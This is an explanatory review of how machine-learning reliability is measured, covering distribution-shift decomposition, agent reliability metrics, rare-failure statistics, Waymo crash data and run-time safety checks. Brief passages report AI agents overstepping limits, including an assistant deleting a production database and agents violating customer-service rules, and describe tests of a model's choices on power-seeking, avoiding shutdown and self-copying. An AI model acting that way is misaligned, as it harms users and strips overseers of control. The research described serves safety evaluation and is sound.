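How much of the 12.5-point rise comes from the new mix of cases depends on which change an analyst applies first. If the analyst changes the mix first and keeps the old error rates, the error is 17.5%, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the higher error rate on hard cases accounts for the other 5. If the analyst changes the error rates first and keeps the old mix, the error rises only to 12%, which leaves 10.5 points for the mix. The results differ because extra errors on hard cases add more to the overall error when hard cases are common.

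Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new settings on the cases they share. Let P be the old setting, Q the new one and S a mix of shared cases. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's expected loss on case x in each setting, and E_S means the average over S. Then

loss in Q − loss in P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The terms on the right measure the following:

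- *More of the known hard cases.* With the old answers, the model does worse on the shared cases than on the old cases as a whole. Developers can give the shared cases more weight in training.
- *Changed answers.* On the same shared cases, the loss is higher in the new setting. Developers may need new labels, or an additional input that accounts for the difference.
- *Unfamiliar cases.* In the new setting, the model does worse on all cases than on the shared ones, because some were rare or absent in training. Developers can collect more of them.

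To build S, Cai and colleagues give each kind of case a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares in the old and new settings. A kind that is missing from either setting gets no weight. In the two-group example, S is 68% easy and 32% hard. Its error is 12.9% at the old error rates and 16.1% at the new ones, so the three terms are 2.9, 3.2 and 6.4 points. The 6.4 points count as "unfamiliar" only because hard cases are more common in the new setting than in S. The two terms for case mix, 2.9 and 6.4, total 9.3 points, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

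Real cases rarely fall into two neat groups, so the method trains a classifier to predict which setting a case came from. The method gives the most weight to cases whose setting the classifier cannot predict. It also needs labelled cases from the new setting, though fewer than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data with shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, and deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to changed answers, and a new West Virginia model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. Whether a shift counts as a change in the answers or in the cases therefore depends on which inputs the data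 record.

Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under. Most of its drop in accuracy on the general population came from unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young people, more of the drop came from hard cases of familiar kinds, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

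The decomposition can also show why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes a network's internal features look alike for old and new satellite images. The method reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and answers, so the model did no better overall than one with ordinary training.

### Shapley attribution

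Another solution to the order problem is to average over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In the two-group example, it attributes (7.5 + 10.5)/2 = 9.0 points to the mix and (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 points to the higher error on hard cases.

| Method | Points from the mix | Points from higher error on hard cases |
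|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Mix second | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Shapley average | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Shared cases | 9.3 | 3.2 |

A Shapley share does not measure how much a repair would lower the error. Restoring the old mix would lower the error from 22.5% to 12%, a gain of 10.5 points, while the mix's Shapley share is 9. Restoring the old error rate on hard cases would gain 5 points, while its share is 3.5. The two gains add up to more than the total rise because either repair alone removes the extra errors that the two changes cause together.

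With more than two factors, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a separate factor. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a question about causes. Suppose a model predicts flu from fever. If more people catch flu, more people have fevers, but the spread of flu causes the shift. In another model, the input might cause the outcome, as smoke exposure causes lung disease. The paper shows that the loss can rise by the same amount in both situations, although the cause differs. In general, data alone cannot show the direction of causation.

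Their method therefore starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each factor is a mechanism, the way one variable depends on its direct causes. The method estimates the loss for every combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting existing cases, then averages each mechanism's contribution over all the orders in which the old mechanisms could be replaced by the new ones. It assumes that the graph is correct, the data include every variable in it, and mechanisms can change independently. The values that each mechanism produces in the new setting must also have been possible in the old one, since reweighting cannot add new cases.

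In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwest, then simulated its deployment at four in the South with data on only 250 patients. Earlier work had found little loss of performance between regions, so Zhang's team removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger shift. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

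Collecting data on more older patients in the Midwest and retraining reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients, with or without the original data. The experiment shows that the method can detect a cause that the researchers had partly created. It is weaker evidence that the other estimated shares are correct, since nobody knows their true values. The causal graph was also an assumption, based on earlier work with the same records.

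### Which variables matter

A full causal graph is often unavailable. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that only requires users to separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the other inputs, such as diagnoses. The method switches the baseline variables to the new setting first, then the other inputs, then the outcomes. In the two-group example, this order would give the "mix first" answer. The method then scores each variable by how well a change in it explains where accuracy was lost. Without a full graph, these scores depend on assumptions about how a change in one variable would affect the rest, so a high score suggests a cause but does not prove it.

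Feng and colleagues took a model trained to predict hospital readmission in general patients and applied it to patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average, so comparing averages did little to explain the drop. Their method singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental illness or substance use in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

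The main cause was different for a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because people with the same recorded characteristics were not equally likely to have public insurance in the two states. Income contributed most to this difference, perhaps because the same income buys more in one state than in the other. These studies used existing data, and neither model was in use.

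*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate. It uses a decision tree to divide people into subgroups, such as employed people who earn less than $50,000, and uses Shapley values to attribute the change in the average to changes in the subgroups' sizes. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, changes in subgroup sizes left less than 6% of the change in predictions unexplained on average, for every type of model tested. The method does not explain changes in accuracy, which can stay the same when the average prediction changes. For example, a bank's model may approve more loans because more applicants can repay, and be as accurate as before.

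### Faults in the data pipeline

Inputs can also change because the software that prepares them breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software fails to match users to their listening records and enters zeros instead, the data show a similar fall in activity even though the users are no more likely to leave than before.

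The service learns only weeks later who left. In the meantime, engineers often watch the inputs, which doesn't tell them how accurate the model is. They can estimate its performance from older labelled data, but the usual methods assume one particular source of change. Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and measured the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| What happened | Assuming no change | Assuming changed users | Assuming a data fault |
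|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records were missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A method that made the wrong assumption about what had changed did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both the fault in the data and the change in the population on the older data. They copy the fault, for example by deleting the same share of users' ages, and reweight the users to match the current population, using inputs that the fault did not affect. They then run the model on the altered data and compare its outputs with the known right answers.

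On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the combined method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The combined method was not always best, since assuming no change gave the smallest error for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data.

The same approach estimates how much each repair would help by running the test with and without the fault. In a simulation of twelve weeks at the music service, one fault affected a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little. In another week, replacing outdated activity data with fresh data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also failed to detect a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. In most of the experiments, the researchers specified which faults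 were present, so real incidents would probably be harder to handle.

### Rebuilt test sets

Before deployment, developers don't know what will change, so they often use accuracy on old data to estimate accuracy on new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this under mild conditions in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for two standard collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3–15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

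Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 new images it would move a score by only about one point. Years of tuning models to the old test images might have inflated their scores, but then the newest models should have lost the most. In fact the better models lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

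A model that scores 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop to an accidental change in the mix of images. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the images by measuring how many annotators accepted each label. With only about ten annotators per image, some doubtful images scored high by chance. More of these entered the new dataset because its candidate pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet, which had already been through a selection. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 annotators per image, who on average accepted 85.2% of the old labels and 80.7% of the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point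 drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other shifts, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the original data, stretching the scales near 0% and 100%, and the points often fell almost perfectly on a line. For example, the line explained 98% of the variation between models for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, using more data or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it. Where such a line holds, developers can test a few models on the new data and predict how the others will do.

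The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not hold for tissue images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Much of the difference between hospitals comes from how they stain and photograph tissue. Zhang and colleagues also studied these images, and attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than changes in the correct label for a given image. Knowing the kind of shift was therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy a particular model would lose. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker relationship between the two accuracies when they added certain kinds of artificial noise to photographs.

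*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) later showed that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that works only on familiar data, like the classifier that took snow as a sign of a bear. Developers who choose the model with the best score on familiar data will then miss the ones that work best on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant input features can together be enough to reverse the relation.

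Shortcuts also undermine a method for predicting accuracy without new labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows one too, so developers can measure agreement on unlabelled cases and infer accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this works almost perfectly without shortcuts. With shortcuts, both relations became curved and agreement lay above accuracy, which would make the forecast too optimistic. Labelling a random sample from the new setting avoids this problem, and 400 cases are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about five percentage points.

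## Measuring how bad failures are

A sample large enough to estimate a model's accuracy is much less useful for estimating how bad its failures can be, because the worst failures are often too rare to appear in it.

### Grading the failures of AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, graded the severity of failures as part of a wider test of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used only the 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench that had passed an earlier check for faulty answers.

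Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
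| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of the violations |

The metrics are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. For example, the score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A system that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, while four successes out of five score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

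For safety, the formula is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

An agent's score is 1 minus the usual product of probability and severity. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as opening an account without checking the customer's identity. A violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is rated low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high, and only the worst violation in each task is included. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as an agent that commits high-severity violations in 2.5% of tasks.

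### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with random word choice turned off wherever the model allowed it. Across runs, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

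Most agents handled faulty tools well but could still fail when given a reworded instruction. Calibration improved in newer models, especially Claude models, but agents remained overconfident on tau-bench. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some were worse. A user might therefore know that an agent fails one task in five but not which answers to check.

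The newest models broke the fewest rules. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge can be unreliable.

### Why safety has a separate score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99, and including that score would probably raise its overall average. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for poor safety.

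This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Its severity scale separates minor failures from serious ones, but it stops at 1.0, so a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whatever the actual harm. An agent that cancels one customer's booking without permission could score 1.0 for severity, and so could one that deletes a company's production database, as an assistant from the software company Replit did in 2025.

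Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability if that accuracy is below 100%. One may always fail the same tasks, which developers can find and block, while the other fails different tasks on each run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would not need separate measures of reliability, because it would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But they point out that the models they tested were far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

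The reply gets weaker as models improve, but the objection never fully applies to safety. Tau-bench marks a task as solved if the final state of the database is correct, so even an agent with perfect accuracy could break rules, for example by changing the right booking without checking the customer's identity.

### The 3/n rule

An agent may also have a perfect safety record because the test was too short. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

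n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Running each of the 26 tau-bench tasks five times gives 130 trials. Even if an agent committed no severe violation in any of them, it could still commit one in up to about 2.3% of tasks. The real limit would be higher, because runs of the same task are not independent.

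In aviation, the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this by testing alone, which would take 10,000 aircraft flying day and night about 34 years. They would need about 4.7 billion hours if one failure occurred.

The system and its conditions of use must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn that a change to a model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence. A developer who updates a model every few months may have to start counting again each time. Pan and colleagues also point out that AI incident records rarely include the amount of use, such as hours worked or tool calls made. Without it, nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. Failures may also cluster, and agents built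 on the same model tend to fail together, so a million trials can provide much less information than a million independent ones.

### When the average loss misleads

The 3/n rule limits how often failures happen, but not how much each one costs. Estimating the cost is especially difficult when losses have a heavy tail. Suppose every failure costs at least one dollar, and the probability that it costs more than x dollars follows a power law:

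P(loss > x) = x^(−1.1)

The average loss is 11 dollars, but half of all failures cost less than 1.88 dollars. Rare failures account for much of the average:

| Losses above | Share of failures | Share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7.9% | 79% |
| $100 | 0.63% | 63% |
| $1,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.000025% | 25% |

Suppose a company estimates its average loss from 100 failures. There is a 95% chance that none of them cost more than 1,000 dollars, in which case the estimate averages about 5.50 dollars, half the true figure. In the other 5% of cases, a single loss above 1,000 dollars adds more than 10 dollars to the estimate, which usually ends up far too high.

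With an exponent of 3 instead of 1.1, the average loss would be $1.50, and 100 failures would usually give a good estimate of it. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average would be infinite, and the sample average would tend to keep growing as the company recorded more failures. If the power law held for losses of every size, 100 failures could distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from one of 3. But real losses often follow a power law only among the largest losses, and a small sample contains few of those.

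Capping every loss at 1,000 dollars would lower the average loss in the first example from 11 dollars to about 6. It would also make the average much easier to estimate, because no single failure could dominate it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the probability of events more extreme than those in the data. Its methods rely on the largest observations, because ordinary ones reveal little about extremes. The estimates assume that the pattern among the largest observations continues beyond them.

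In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to harmful answers that appear only after many thousands of queries. A normal test records whether each query produced a harmful answer. The researchers instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and gives a harmful answer once, the query will almost always look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

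Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to a larger n. In a made-up example, Q is one in 100 million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000, so its base-10 logarithm has halved from −8 to −4. If the logarithm halves again with each tenfold increase in n, Q will be 1% for n = 10,000 and 10% for n = 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but in a release with 100,000 queries, the worst query would produce one about one time in ten.

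For the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from the model's word probabilities.

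These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

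The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various instructions for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, while the simpler method's were off by 0.12. In the harder cases, where the bad choice had never been the more likely one during the test, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

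All of these forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, so they do not account for attackers who adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts can also change considerably depending on which ten queries happen to score highest. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular model answers billions.

Developers also need to know how likely they are to meet at least one very risky query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that the worst of n independent queries has a risk above a threshold τ:

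P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − P(risk of one query ≤ τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, 10,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

These methods forecast how often a behaviour will happen, but not how severe it is. Somebody has to decide in advance that a recipe for a poison is worse than a rude reply. To apply the theory to severity, researchers would need a measured loss for each failure, including enough large losses to fit the tail of the distribution.

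### Waymo's crash record

Road traffic is one of the few areas where researchers can compare an AI system's failures with those of people, grade by grade. Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities, publishes its mileage and crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in five areas. The approximate counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

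| Severity class | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The classes overlap, since a crash that kills someone also counts as an injury crash. The data include all crashes in each class, regardless of fault. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, in which a front wheel came off.

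The reductions depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the difference between the cities' percentage reductions comes from the baseline.

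For injury crashes, the company also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The company does not correct the human rates for the other two classes, so those rates may be too low.

The average human driver may also be too lenient a baseline because, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring how its cars change road safety. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but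 a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs the stricter comparison.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021–2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 1,692 records from several companies and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify. They judged 22% of these crashes possibly reportable.

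Sixty-four of those crashes involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable.

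At the human crash rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, but it had 64. Allowing only for chance, the reduction is plausibly between roughly 60% and 76%. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study has far too few Waymo crashes to compare with millions of human ones. But the huge human sample does not weaken the comparison, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The objection is much stronger for Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

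A more serious problem is that people and Waymo drive in different places. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower crashes usually do less harm. A fairer comparison would match streets by speed limit as well as location. The results also do not apply to freeways.

### What the mileage can settle

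Across all five areas combined, Waymo has driven enough to show that its rate of serious crashes is below the human baseline. It had three such crashes, while the human rate would produce 58 over the same distance. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of between about 0.6 and 8.8, which is a reduction of 85–99% if the baseline is right. Some individual cities have too few miles for such a conclusion. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but the human rate would produce only about 1.9, so an average driver would have a 15% chance of having none.

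Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference, so it doesn't report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 2021–2024 data, but by the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without one shows only that the rate is below six per 100 million miles. If human drivers in these cities have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing a lower rate would require about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. With one fatal crash, it would require about 470 million.

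Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but a driverless car can fail in other ways. In one case that Teoh and colleagues mention, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person along the road.

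Failures that affect a whole fleet, such as a faulty software update, are even harder to rule out using mileage data. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. If no such failure happened in that time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 220 per billion hours, compared with aviation's target of one.

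## Limits enforced outside the model

Rare, severe failures are hard to measure, but engineers can sometimes limit the damage without knowing how often such failures happen. A delivery robot that cannot move faster than walking pace will not hit anyone at 30 km/h, however badly its vision software fails. The usual tool is a run-time limit, a check outside the model that blocks or alters its outputs while it runs.

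### Output checks

The simplest run-time limit is an output check, which compares each output with a fixed rule before anything acts on it. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) mentions an electric vehicle whose software kept speed and steering angle below set maxima, whatever the learned controller commanded. An online shop can limit prices the same way. If an item normally costs 100 dollars and the software rejects any price below 80, a pricing error can cost the shop at most 20 dollars per item. The total loss still depends on how many items customers buy before somebody notices, so the shop also needs a limit on quantity.

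To learn how such checks work in practice, Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five experienced software architects at Finnish companies in October 2020, for about two hours each. The architects had worked on machine-learning projects in areas such as banking, media and telecommunications. They had seen models give plainly wrong outputs for some inputs, receive broken or incomplete data, and go out of date as their users changed. Sometimes the model worked but the software around it failed. On one platform, an indexing mistake gave every user the predictions meant for the previous user. A limit on the range of outputs would not have caught this, because each prediction looked normal.

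The architects found fixed limits more useful on outputs than on inputs. They recommended them for business rules and for outputs that are certainly wrong, such as a negative age or two passengers in the same seat. Executives might not even approve an automatic pricing model without upper and lower limits. The system also needs something to use in place of a rejected output. One architect had used default outputs. For example, a media site whose recommendation model fails can show its most popular items instead of an empty page.

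But the architects warned against adding many more limits than these. Each limit contains an assumption about what the right answer can be, and the assumption may be wrong or become wrong. A ceiling of 120 dollars on the shop's price prevents absurdly high prices, but if the shop's costs rise to 130 dollars, it forces the shop to lose money on every sale. Developers who allow only the outputs they expect also lose much of the benefit of using a model, because it may find good answers they did not foresee.

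Fixed limits also miss errors that appear only across many outputs. If a bank's model used to approve half of all loan applications and suddenly approves all of them, each approval may still be within the rules. The architects therefore often suggested also monitoring the distribution of outputs, and thought developers should do this more than they did. Monitoring can reveal a problem, but only after the model has made some bad decisions.

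The interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners choose and why. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm the checks prevent, because the researchers relied on the recollections of five people they found through existing contacts and did not measure failures with and without the checks.

### A braking rule

A fixed speed limit is crude, since 20 metres per second (72 km/h) may be safe on an empty road but not just behind a stationary lorry. A better check takes the distance to the nearest obstacle into account. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes start to work after a delay t, and it then slows at a constant rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

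d = v × t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they slow it, so it needs 35 metres. The same formula gives these distances for other speeds:

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 6.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 25 m | 35 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 56.25 m | 71.25 m |

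A checker can apply the rule to every command from the driving model. At 20 m/s, the checker lets the model keep driving until a stationary obstacle is 35 metres away, then overrides it and brakes. The rule also limits speed in poor visibility. If the sensors can detect obstacles only 20 metres ahead in fog, the car may drive at up to 14.3 m/s.

If the assumptions hold, the car stops in time no matter what the model does. But suppose the sensor overestimates every distance by 10 metres. The checker then starts to brake when the obstacle is really 25 metres away. The car uses up 10 metres during the delay and has 15 left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

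√(20² − 2 × 8 × 15) ≈ 12.6 m/s

If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 metres, they can restore the guarantee by requiring 45 metres instead of 35. A margin does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. The guarantee also depends on the road. If water halves the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop, and a checker that still requires only 35 will let it hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

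### The Simplex architecture

Once a checker overrides the model, something else has to control the machine. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, this is a second, simpler controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe three parts:

- The *high-performance controller*, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
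- The *safe controller* can do less, but engineers understand it well. It may only know how to brake.
- The *safety monitor* repeatedly checks the state of the system and decides which controller's commands take effect.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For the car, this means switching before the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance.

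*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for systems too complex to verify completely. The learned controller remains unverified, but it may act only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

Nesti and colleagues built a version for a small wheeled rover, which a neural network drove along a winding corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle or wall came within a set distance. It lowered the cap to 1 m/s at a second, closer threshold, and at a third it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar readings.

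The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than before, but the caps slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. This one successful run does not show that the thresholds at the sides are safe at the higher speed. The researchers had made those thresholds smaller to avoid constant false stops, because the corridor was only about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s, which was no longer true under the simulated attack.

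### What a cautious checker costs

A checker that stops a car too readily prevents crashes but makes the car useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this effect in a driving simulator. They made the driving model miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. An older design, Perception Simplex, adds a separate obstacle detector that uses only lidar and geometry, and brakes to a stop if the model misses a nearby obstacle. The newer design also uses the driving model's lane detection, and releases the accelerator instead of braking if the obstacle is in the next lane.

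The researchers ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten times with it in the next lane:

| Design | Runs with a collision, own lane | Routes completed, next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 100% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0% | 70% |

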